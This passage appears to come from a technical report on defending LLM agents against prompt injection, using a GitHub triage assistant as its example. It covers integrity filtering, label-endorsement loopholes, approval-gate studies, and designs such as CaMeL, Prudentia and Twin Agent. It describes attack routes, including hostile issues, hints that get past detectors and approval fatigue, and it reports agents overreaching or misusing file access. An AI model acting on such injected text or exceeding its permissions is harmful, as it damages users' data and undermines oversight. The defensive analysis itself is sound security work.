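They also found that dynamic taint-tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers private data that a system copies or uses in a computation. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover implicit flows, in which someone can infer private data from whether an action happened. Suppose a plan posts a standard thank-you on a public issue unless a private file names the person who reported it. The message contains nothing private, but that person can infer from its absence that they are in the file. The fault that Peters-Gill and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter is also an implicit flow, though it affects integrity.

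### GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub's product includes the integrity half of this method. Its integrity filtering uses a gateway between the agent and GitHub's tools, which checks each item a tool returns and removes those below a set integrity level before the model sees them. The checks on requested changes, which GitHub calls safe outputs, limit what the agent can send out.

The gateway uses a GitHub-specific guard to label each item with a set of tags, based on details such as whether a comment's author belongs to the project. A small reference monitor then compares the sets of tags without interpreting them. Developers can therefore add another source, such as a company's internal issue tracker, by writing a new guard, without changing the monitor.

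GitHub defines five levels:

| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories; trusted bots; pull requests on public repositories that don't come from an outside copy |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
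| None | Content from newcomers and people with no connection to the project |
| Blocked | Content from accounts that the maintainers have blocked |

Maintainers choose one of the first four as the minimum, and the gateway always removes blocked content. GitHub's *Weekly Update* of 18 March 2026 announced that public repositories would use "approved" unless maintainers chose otherwise. Private repositories have no filter by default.

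The default is awkward for triage because the assistant's job is to read reports from outsiders. GitHub suggests "unapproved" for sorting community issues, but that setting still excludes complete newcomers. It mainly stops throwaway accounts, since an attacker could become a contributor by getting one spelling correction accepted. For the assistant to read everyone's reports, maintainers have to choose "none", and GitHub then advises them to review the agent's output before applying it.

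Filtering is more useful for agents that work on an issue after triage. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* discusses setting "approved" on these downstream agents. The triage recommender could read every issue because it can only propose a few values. A second agent that writes bug fixes would see an outsider's issue only after a maintainer had endorsed it.

Stored data needs the same separation, or the triage agent could leave text for the coding agent to read later. GitHub therefore divides the agents' cache memory into branches by integrity level, and a run can write only to the branch for its own level. This does not protect the build cache, the kind of store involved in the Cline case.

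### Secrecy tracking and enforcement

GitHub Next says that the gateway tracks secrecy labels but does not enforce them, so integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos". If the filter admits a stranger's issue, the agent can still publish what it reads from a private repository.

GitHub's documentation also describes a secrecy check on outputs, but under the default settings the check may block nothing. GitHub's *gh aw mcpg@v0.1.18*, the documentation for one version of the gateway, says that an output channel accepts writes only from agents with matching secrecy labels. GitHub explains elsewhere that the compiler derives the accepted labels from the list of repositories the agent may read. The output accepts data from the repositories named in that list, or accepts everything if the list is set to "all", which is the default when maintainers set only an integrity level.

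A check built this way compares the agent's clearance with a list made from that same clearance, without accounting for who can read the public issue where the comment will appear. In GitLost, the correct label for that issue was the empty set, but such a list accepts everything.

This may have changed since Noma published its findings. On 12 July 2026, six days later, GitHub's developers were adding a setting called `private-to-public-flows` to the project's code. It lets maintainers exempt particular servers from limits on moving private data to public places, or turn those limits off altogether, though a strict mode rejects the second option. Exemptions make sense only if the limits exist, so GitHub appears to have started enforcing at least part of the secrecy rule. The code change doesn't show which released versions include the limits or how much they block, so maintainers should not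 assume that an older workflow has them.

### Who may raise a label

If the integrity rules had no exceptions, the coding agent could never work on a stranger's bug report. GitHub therefore offers several ways to endorse untrusted content, which means raising its integrity label. Maintainers can list trusted users and bots, choose issue labels that signal approval, or turn on a feature that counts reactions such as a thumbs-up. They can also block users, choose labels that signal refusal, or count a thumbs-down. A refusal overrides an approval, and a block overrides everything, so when two maintainers disagree, the agent has less to read.

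Every endorsement relies on trusting something other than the text itself. Adding a user to the trusted list, for example, approves whatever that user's account posts, including passages copied from strangers. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the gateway will still treat comments from that account as approved.

Trusted bots carry a similar risk. Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses, may be reliable, but its pull requests often quote the packages' release notes, which other people wrote. The rule that everything in a private repository is approved has the same weakness, since an employee may paste a customer's email into an issue. Merging raises a pull request to the highest level, even though the maintainer may have examined the code closely but only skimmed the description.

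A stranger can exploit a triage assistant that is allowed to apply approval labels. GitHub Next gives "triaged" as an example of a label that marks an issue as approved. GitHub's published rules raise the level of any issue with such a label, with no stated condition on who added it. If "triaged" is on the assistant's list of permitted labels, a stranger's issue can make the recommender propose it, and the fixed program will add it. The coding agent will then receive the hostile issue as approved content. Maintainers can prevent this by keeping approval labels off the assistant's list. Reactions are safer in this respect because the gateway counts them only from accounts at or above a set level, which is "approved" by default.

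An endorsement can also remain in place after someone changes the approved text. GitHub's rules for working out an item's level don't mention later edits. Unless the system checks for them, a stranger could file a harmless report, wait for a maintainer to approve it and then rewrite it. A safer design would tie the endorsement to the version the maintainer approved and withdraw it when the text changes.

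Some exceptions come from the software rather than from a maintainer's choice. GitHub's *Weekly Update* of 23 March 2026 reports a fix for workflows that logged in through a GitHub App, a common way to give automated programs access. Before the fix, logging in this way exempted public repositories from the minimum integrity level. Another gap can arise before the agent starts. A proxy filters what GitHub's command-line tool returns to the setup steps, but it applies only the minimum level and the list of repositories, not the lists of blocked users or refusal labels. Maintainers can also turn the proxy off. If a setup step saves a blocked user's comment to a file that the agent later reads, the comment may reach the model without passing through the gateway.

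Secrecy labels need exceptions too, because organisations sometimes want to publish information drawn from private data. Removing a secrecy label is called declassification, and even a small release can do harm. Suppose the triage assistant compares new issues with a private list of unfixed security flaws and publicly marks any match as a duplicate. Each answer reveals only whether an issue matches, but an attacker could file issues describing plausible flaws and learn which ones are real. This attack needs no prompt injection, since the assistant would be working as intended.

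The maintainers could have the program record the match in the private tracker instead. The write rule allows this because the tracker is already cleared for the information. A maintainer can then decide what to tell the person who filed the issue.

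## Deciding what a human approves

Several of the designs so far leave the final decision to a person. A maintainer reads the triage assistant's reply before the program posts it, and CaMeL can ask the user before sending an email to an unknown address. Both are approval gates, where an action waits until a person accepts or rejects it. An attacker who controls the recommender must then get a request approved by someone who may be busy, see very little of what led to it, and have already accepted many similar requests.

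### When a person should decide

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, recommends that operators require human approval for high-stakes actions and make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a reviewer. As quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance calls for approval "where the cost of error is high", such as when resetting a system or deleting critical records.

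A person should decide whether to allow an action when the action is hard to undo, no rule can decide it, and the person can see evidence not written by the model. The severity of a possible error doesn't by itself determine who should decide, because a fixed program may catch the error more reliably, or a person may have no way of seeing it.

If people can easily reverse an action, asking them first gains little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, the damage was easy to repair in 31% of cases, took substantial effort in 29% and was at least partly permanent in 40%. People also have to notice an action before they can reverse it. Where the reports showed whether users noticed the damage, most saw it at once, but in 10%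 of cases they found out later and in 8% they stayed unaware.

Where a rule can decide, a program should apply it, as with the rule that keeps contractors out of production systems.

The reviewer needs evidence that is independent of the model, and this requirement is the easiest to overlook. If the reviewer sees only the model's summary, an attacker who controls the model writes both the request and the argument for approving it. The original issue is better evidence than a summary, but the attacker may have written it too, so it can only show what the reporter wrote, not whether it is true.

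Applied to the triage example, these tests send few actions to a maintainer.

| Action | Can maintainers undo it? | Evidence the model did not write | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a listed label | Yes | The issue | The program |
| Link a possible duplicate | Yes | Both issues | The program |
| Close an issue as a duplicate | Yes, if somebody notices | Both issues, side by side | A maintainer |
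| Post a reply in free text | Only partly, since people may already have acted on it | The issue and the manual | A maintainer |
| Post a link to an unlisted site | Only partly | The list of permitted sites | The program, which refuses |

### What the request has to show

An approval prompt that shows only the next step can lead a careful person to approve exactly what they had forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why. A user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy individual invoice lines into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks acceptable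 on its own.

They tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, of which half were harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
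| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen shows the user's instruction word for word. It also shows the tool, file and recipient as a separate monitor recorded them, without relying on the agent's account. A one-sentence summary covers what the file was built from and where it would go, with links to the supporting events. The screen includes no verdict on whether the action breaks the instruction, so the reviewer decides.

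Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain. After adjustment, arranging them reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and reviewers who know that half the requests are harmful are probably more alert than people who see one a month. When harm depended on a chain of several steps, the last two screens did equally badly, with reviewers approving 7 of 30 harmful requests on each.

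A useful approval request states what the action will do and where each value in it came from. For the triage reply, the maintainer should see the text as it will appear in public, the issue it will go to, and a note that the issue number came from GitHub's record of the event while the wording came from a model that had read a stranger's text. A program can show this only if it has tracked where values came from, so the labels used in information-flow control are also useful here. If the source of a value wasn't recorded, the screen should show that. In a separate test, the monitor that supplies the evidence detected 107 of 120 harmful actions, and a reviewer who trusted it completely would have had no warning about some of the other 13.

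Showing a human everything the agent did isn't a good basis for approval. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and quick judgement, with little full review.

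People can also work hard at checking and still miss the evidence that matters. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected what the agent had produced, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. If designers know which evidence would settle a decision, they should have a fixed program fetch it and put it in the request. For example, a request to close a duplicate issue should show the two issues side by side, without the model's description of how similar they are.

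### Running exactly what the person approved

Approval protects nothing if the software can run something else afterwards. The actor should build the complete request from checked values, store it where the model can't change it, and display that stored copy. When the person accepts, the actor runs the stored copy once. If the text, the target or an attached file has changed since it was displayed, the approval lapses and the actor asks again. A program can detect changes with a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the data that will almost certainly differ if the data changes. Hossain and colleagues list the same requirement in their design principles, and their gate ties each approval to the arguments the reviewer saw.

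This works best when the request contains everything that determines the effect. Zhong and colleagues give the counterexample of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file, which the prompt doesn't show. Holding the command fixed gives no protection if somebody can alter the file, and even an unaltered file may do things the reviewer never saw. They also reproduce a prompt from OpenAI's Codex with an option to approve an editing command and not be asked about it again. A decision about one file would then cover later edits that nobody has looked at.

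As with endorsed content, the maintainers should tie an approval to one version of the issue as well as to the reply's wording. Suppose a maintainer approves "Yes, that is the right setting", and the reporter edits the question before the program posts the answer. The approved reply would then endorse something else. The program can catch an edit made before posting but can't prevent a later one, so a reply that restates what it confirms is safer than a bare yes.

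### How many harmful requests get through

The most direct evidence on how people answer such requests comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task called for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

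The study compared three arrangements:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people relied on a model that allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule said "allow", "ask" or "never".

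Standing rules gave the weakest protection. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with the reviewing model blocked 53.9%, and those with standing rules blocked about 40%. After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than individual approval (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). The gap between standing rules and the reviewing model was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

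The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left them to decide case by case during the day, and they usually said yes. A person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under this arrangement. The day's tasks never required reading private information, so choosing "never" for it would not have interfered with them, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". All three groups reported a similar, high sense of control.

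In an exploratory analysis of individual requests, participants who were asked about every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching ones, or 40.3%. Approval depended heavily on the action. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, while only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. The approval rate for the six actions other than the phone call was 32%.

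Yan tested overreach, not prompt injection. No attacker chose the actions, and participants read neutral descriptions of what each one would do. An attacker would try to make a harmful request look ordinary, which could raise the approval rate. On the other hand, many of the overreaching actions were arguably helpful, and people might be more likely to refuse a harmful request such as sending a security code to a stranger. The 40.3% figure is therefore a rough guide to how people treat plausible requests, and it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

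It is still useful for showing the effect of repeated requests. If a person approves each harmful request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* requests passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.403 and five requests, this is 1 − 0.597⁵, or about 92%. The table repeats the calculation with other approval rates.

| Chance of approving each harmful request | At least one of five passes | At least one of ten passes |
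|---|---|---|
| 55.0%, the plain prompt in Hossain and colleagues | 98% | over 99% |
| 40.3%, individual approval in Yan | 92% | 99% |
| 24.2%, the best screen in Hossain and colleagues | 75% | 94% |
| 5%, a hypothetical careful reviewer | 23% | 40% |

Real decisions aren't independent, since a careful person is careful on several requests in a row and a misleading display misleads every time. But the calculation still shows how much depends on what happens after a refusal. If the first refusal cancels only that action, the attacker gets four more attempts. If it suspends the whole run until somebody has investigated, no request can pass unless the first one does, and the chance that at least one passes drops from 92% to 40.3%. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to prioritise reviewing denied actions, which is a reason to treat a refusal as a possible sign of attack. By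 the same arithmetic, an attack that needs all five requests to pass would succeed about 1% of the time.

### Why asking more often can lower safety

Asking a human to approve more actions can let more harmful ones through if the reviewer pays less attention to each request as the number grows. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests when reviewing ten a day, but only 50% when reviewing a hundred. Of a hundred requests that day, five are harmful: four among the ten riskiest and one among the ninety routine ones. If the system asks only about the ten riskiest, the reviewer stops 3.6 harmful requests on average, and the routine one goes through unseen. If it asks about all hundred, the reviewer sees all five harmful requests but stops only 2.5 on average.

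*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, after which each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the reviewer would have a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this simulation to 125 coding actions, chosen to be difficult, which a model had scored for risk. When the system referred all of them to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it referred only the riskiest 64%.

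Turan assumed the shape of the decline rather than measuring fatigue in people, and says the main result follows from that assumption. The simulation shows that asking about everything can be worse than asking about less, but a designer can't use it to work out how much to ask a real team.

Zhong and colleagues examined 290 reports of agents going wrong in real use, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompts did not tell them enough to decide. (Some reports fall into both groups.) The researchers connect the first group with the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions other users stopped. Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the reports, so most of the evidence concerns agents that made mistakes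 without an attacker involved.

Yan's results don't show people tiring of prompts. People who answered 18 prompts approved 40.3% of the overreach, compared with 46.1% for people who answered ten. However, 18 decisions at about eight seconds each take less than three minutes, and someone who uses an agent all day would face a very different load. It is plausible that people tire, and the reports of users switching prompts off support this, but none of these studies shows how quickly it happens.

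Because a reviewer's attention is limited, an attacker who can trigger approval requests can also exhaust it. The triage program should therefore cap how many approval requests one account or one issue can generate, and hold the rest without running them. When the reviewer is overloaded, actions should wait and never run without approval.

### Saving approval for the decisions that need it

An agent can ask for approval less often if it works on a copy. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so one review at the end replaces many prompts. It still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password, because reading can't be undone. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the copy, where the user would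 still have had to spot them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with ordinary prompts and made fewer requests to the user. The approach doesn't work for emails or public comments, which reach other people at once.

A fixed gate can handle many other cases before they reach a person. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions by itself, the number of harmful runs that did damage fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The gate blocked anything it lacked the records to judge, and when the researchers removed part of those records, the share of legitimate runs completed fell to 76.7%. They suggest sending such cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing. People would then judge the cases the rules can't decide, provided that gaps in the records are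 rare enough not to create another stream of routine prompts.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of oversight methods for computer-use agents that is consistent with this. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on their ability to correct them.

Approval gates are still worth keeping. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action stopped about three fifths of the overreach that would otherwise have gone ahead, and still let 94% of the necessary actions through. People refused 45% of the harmful requests even with the plainest screen that Hossain and colleagues tried. Human approval misses too much to be the only protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it is very useful after a program has removed most of the dangerous requests.

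Approval suits decisions that are rare and easy to read. The public post about travelling, which 27 of 34 people refused, is a good example because the user can learn from one short sentence everything that will happen and why they might mind. A generated shell command is very hard to read by comparison. Designers can often make an action easier to judge by narrowing the tool, so that the request is "post this text on issue 412" and has only one possible meaning.

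The triage assistant's maintainers could handle routine replies separately from free-text ones. Many replies will say nearly the same thing, such as asking which version the reporter is using. Yan suggests that when someone keeps approving similar actions, the system could propose a narrow rule for them to confirm. The maintainers could approve a fixed wording of the version question once, and the program could then post it whenever the recommender selects it. An attacker could get the question posted on the wrong issue, which would be a nuisance, but couldn't change its wording. Free-text replies would still need a maintainer's approval, but there would be few enough to check each one against the issue and the manual.

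## Measuring the capability given up

Separation makes an agent less useful, but the loss varies widely from task to task. The maintainers in the triage example lose almost nothing when a fixed program applies the labels, but they lose much more if they also wanted the assistant to confirm bugs by following the steps in the reports. To judge the loss, they need to know which tasks the agent can no longer do as well and what they would otherwise have to do to keep it safe.

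### Which tasks suffer

Under strict separation, only values from a fixed list and variables whose contents are hidden from the planner can pass from the untrusted text to the planner or the actor. Tasks then fall into three groups.

| Effect of separation | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Labelling an issue, routing a support request, extracting a date from an invoice | The answer fits a narrow field, and the next step is known in advance |
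| Slower | Posting a free-text reply, paying a bill whose recipient appears only in an email | A person has to check something that came from untrusted text |
| Impossible in the strict form | Following a bug report's steps, working through a to-do list in an email, recovering from an unexpected error | The right next action depends on text the planner may not read |

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, express the cause in a simple notation. An ordinary agent chooses each action *A* from the trusted text *T*, the untrusted text *U* and the history *I* of its steps so far:

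*A* = π(*T*, *U*, *I*)

Here π is the model. Under strict separation, the privileged model chooses from π(*T*, ∅, *I*), with nothing in place of the untrusted text. An agent that fixes its plan at the start has even less information, because it chooses every step from π(*T*, ∅, ∅), before it has any history.

A plan fixed in advance therefore can't use anything the agent learns later. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that involve no attacker. In one, an agent plans to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the service has retired the web address in the plan. The new address is in the service's documentation, which the planner can't read, so the agent may repeat the failed call and never finish. In the other, a coding agent has to fix failing tests. It can plan to run the tests, read the log and change the code, but it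 can't choose the change until it has read the log, and each change may cause a different failure. A planner can write branches for a few likely errors, but not for everything a debugging session might reveal.

A narrow channel loses information in a different way, by discarding detail. The triage recommender can report that an issue is a high-priority bug, but a coding agent can't learn from those two values which function fails or how to trigger the failure.

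The survey by Wang and colleagues divides tasks that depend on text read at run time into five types. The agent may have to choose a tool, fill in a parameter, follow an if-else condition, calculate a value such as a minimum, or obey instructions in a document the user has told it to follow. The survey concludes that 34 of 41 published defences can't support such tasks without a person's help. That count understates what some of these defences can do. CaMeL, for example, is among the 34 but can fill in parameters from untrusted text and take branches written in advance, although an attacker may be able to influence both. The main obstacle for a fixed plan is the fifth type, because the planner can't write a branch for instructions it has never seen.

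Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and leaves the agent to do whatever the content says. Some of the capability that separation removes was therefore already unsafe to use on untrusted text.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Researchers usually report the capability lost to separation as a fall in task completion, as they have for CaMeL. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Aashish Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that this comparison leaves out the main benefit of separation, which is that the agent needs the user's approval less often. Earlier studies required the protected agent to finish every task without breaking a policy or asking anyone. They compared it with an unprotected agent that could act freely, although in a real product that agent would have to stop repeatedly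 for approval.

They propose two measures of autonomy. The first, human-in-the-loop load, is the total number of approvals a person would have to give across all the tasks the agent completes. The second is the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) ÷ (all tasks)

TCR@0 covers tasks the agent completes entirely alone. With no limit on *k*, the measure becomes the usual completion rate.

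Kolluri and colleagues applied these measures to four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks before every consequential action, much as a coding assistant might. The second adds information-flow control and asks only when an action would break a policy. The third is FIDES, which also hides untrusted values in variables. The fourth is their own design, Prudentia. With GPT-5, the averages over five runs were:

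| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with information-flow control | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

When neither agent can request approval, FIDES's task completion rate is 22 percentage points higher than the basic agent's. If the basic agent can request unlimited approvals and FIDES still can't request any, security seems to lower the completion rate by about 15 points (57.1% against 72.3%). Prudentia completes about as many tasks without approvals as the basic agent does with unlimited approvals.

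Prudentia uses the same enforcement as FIDES but also gives its planner the tool restrictions and the trust level of the planner's own context. FIDES doesn't give its planner the policies, so the planner may read an untrusted value it didn't need, and the system will then require approval for later consequential actions. Before Prudentia's planner reads a hidden value, it has to explain why and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

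The planner can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a user asks the agent to work through ten jobs listed in an email, the user can approve the email once rather than approve ten actions. This moves the to-do list from the impossible group to the slower one, but if the user overlooks a hostile instruction in the email, the system will treat it as trusted for all ten jobs.

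The gains depend on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%) and needed more approvals in total (23.8 against 7.8). Both completed fewer tasks than the basic agent, even with unlimited approvals. FIDES's low approval total is partly misleading because it counts only approvals for completed tasks, and FIDES completed the fewest tasks overall.

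On WASP, the benchmark of attacks on web agents, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 per task. But the users in WASP only want to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never has to read what strangers wrote. The result shows how well separation works on tasks in the first group, but not how well it works on tasks in the third.

The measures assume that a person approves every legitimate action and stops every malicious one. Yan's participants did much worse, so cutting the number of requests may improve safety as well as save time. The load also counts a long email and a single click as one approval each, although the email takes more effort to check. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control can replace approvals only as a defence against attack. An agent can also misunderstand its user when there is no attacker,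 and an organisation that relies on approvals to catch such mistakes will have to keep requiring approval.

### Passing short hints to the privileged model

Twin Agent tries to recover tasks in the third group by letting a little free text through. An Explore Agent reads everything, including the untrusted text, but can't take privileged actions. A Safe Agent can act but never reads the untrusted text directly. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint about what to do next.

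The Explore Agent can see the Safe Agent's history, so its hints can include only what the Safe Agent lacks for its next step instead of summarising the whole bug report. Hu and colleagues limited hints to 100 characters for coding tasks and 200 for AgentDojo. A second model checks each hint for prompt injection and blocks any that looks suspicious, and the Safe Agent is instructed to treat hints as background information.

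They tested the design on 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, after planting hostile instructions in the issues.

| Agent, using GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Strictly separated, with no messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The strictly separated agent was bound to do badly because it had to fix a bug without any information from the report. AgentDojo provides a better comparison. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of the AgentDojo tasks and CaMeL completed 30.9%. Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL fewer retries than usual to save computing costs, but they put its usual score at about 35%. Twin Agent did better than the unprotected agent on three of the four sets of tasks, but on the workplace messaging tasks it completed 66.7%, against 90.5% for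 the unprotected agent.

This flexibility removes the guarantee of control-flow integrity, because a hint can lead the Safe Agent to run a command that no earlier plan contained. Fixed code still keeps the issue away from the Safe Agent and limits the length of each hint. But a hint of 100 ASCII characters can carry up to 700 bits, compared with 27 bits for the triage program's three narrow fields, and the Explore Agent can send a new hint at every step.

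Hu and colleagues rely instead on the observation that recent models are hard to hijack with a short text. To test this, they built an adaptive attack that took over the Explore Agent and made it forward hostile hints. The attack succeeded in 11 of 232 runs (4.7%), and at least one hostile hint got past the detector in 57 runs. When they repeated the 11 successful attacks five times each, every repeat failed. Success therefore seems to depend partly on chance, and an attacker who can keep opening issues gets more chances. When they varied the hint limit from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints helped the agent complete more tasks but also made attacks more likely to succeed.

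They acknowledge that the design offers no formal guarantee. Their attacks on coding tasks also had only two goals, writing a code to a new file and deleting an existing file. Both look out of place in a bug fix. An attacker who wanted the agent to write a subtly insecure fix could send hints that looked like ordinary debugging advice, and these results don't show how often that would work.

### Letting the plan change

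Xiang and colleagues instead let the agent revise its plan. In their architecture, a planner model writes a plan and a policy that states what the agent may do. A separate approver checks both. An executor then proposes each action, and an enforcer allows or blocks it under the policy. The result goes back to the planner, which can revise the plan for the next step.

The policy has to change too. An agent investigating a crash may discover halfway through that it needs to read a log on the production server that nobody could have named at the start. Fixed rules can also be too strict and too lenient at once. In AgentDojo, CaMeL's rule for sending money requires the recipient to come from the user, so it would block a legitimate request to pay a bill if the account details were in the bill. But the rule doesn't place a comparable restriction on the amount. If a user asks the agent to pay a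 friend back for flowers and the agent looks up the price, a false price on a web page could inflate the payment.

Revising the plan brings back the original problem, because untrusted text influences what the agent does next. Xiang and colleagues propose that a model judge each revision without seeing the text that prompted it. In the billing example, the judge would see only structured details of the change, such as the old address, the new address and the reason for the call. This would make it much harder for an attacker to give the judge instructions.

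The attacker could still supply false facts. If a hostile page named the new billing address, the proposed change would have the same form as an honest one. A company could prevent much of this with a fixed list of approved addresses, but only for changes it had anticipated. Xiang and colleagues accept that relying on a model's judgement rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim instead to defeat low-effort attacks and make the rest difficult. Their position paper contains no measurements of how well the architecture would do this.

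Xiang and colleagues give an example close to the triage assistant. A developer asks a coding agent to triage an issue and propose a fix, and the issue's steps for reproducing the bug include downloading and running a program. This is relevant to the task, but the program could steal credentials or alter the repository. They argue that even a perfect model couldn't determine whether the developer would accept that risk, so the decision must come from a person or an organisation's rules.

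The maintainers could instead let an agent follow the steps in an issue on a disposable machine that has no credentials, no network connection and no storage shared with other jobs. The agent would return one of three values: the bug appeared, it didn't appear, or the steps failed to run. A hostile issue could produce a false answer and waste a maintainer's time, but the machine would hold nothing valuable to steal or change. The agent still couldn't test some reports, such as those that require downloading a package or connecting to a live service.

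### Computing costs and staff time

Most of these designs call models more often, which adds expense and delay. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) measured both on 1,091 ordinary web tasks with INTACT, a system that plans its actions on a page one element at a time. Isolation roughly doubled the cost of a task, but the median increase was only $0.0023. The delay was a bigger drawback, but the researchers estimate that running more of the model calls in parallel would cut the median planning time by about 85%.

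Other designs cost more. Twin Agent costs about twice as much as an unprotected coding agent at its shorter hint limits. Prudentia cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents per AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, roughly four to ten times as much as the basic agent with information-flow control, though its designers had not tried to reduce the cost. For COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues report a cost of $0.33 per task with their standard method and $0.59 with a method that does more planning before the agent acts.

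A low cost can also be a bad sign. Wang and colleagues tested several defences on tasks that depend on text read at run time, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy, took only 79% as long as an unprotected agent. It was faster because it often refused early, and it completed fewer than 30% of the tasks. (They didn't test CaMeL.)

For the triage assistant, staff time matters far more than computing. Suppose the repository receives 200 issues a day, the program handles 90% of them automatically, and a maintainer spends three minutes on each of the rest. The daily review time is the number of issues, multiplied by the share that needs review and the minutes per review:

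200 × 0.10 × 3 = 60 minutes

| Arrangement | Issues reviewed | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer reviews every recommendation | 200 | 600 minutes |
| A maintainer reviews one issue in four | 50 | 150 minutes |
| A maintainer reviews one issue in ten | 20 | 60 minutes |
| An unseparated agent acts without review | 0 | 0 minutes |

Separation saves nine hours a day compared with reviewing everything, but takes an hour more than letting an agent act unchecked. Kolluri and colleagues likewise note that the apparent loss in their benchmarks depends on whether the alternative is a supervised or an unsupervised agent. If the maintainers would never let an agent with write access act on strangers' text alone, the fair comparison is with the 600 minutes a day that reviewing everything takes.

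The calculation leaves out mistakes. If 5% of the 180 automatic decisions were wrong and each took four minutes to find and correct, the maintainers would spend another 36 minutes a day. But an unseparated agent would make similar mistakes, so most of that time would be due to automation in general. By comparison, if separation raised the computing cost of each issue by INTACT's median increase, it would add 46 cents a day.

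### Whether deployed agents need the flexibility

Xiang and colleagues regard the ability to adapt as a key source of an agent's usefulness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that existing benchmarks hide the value of this ability. They found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan.

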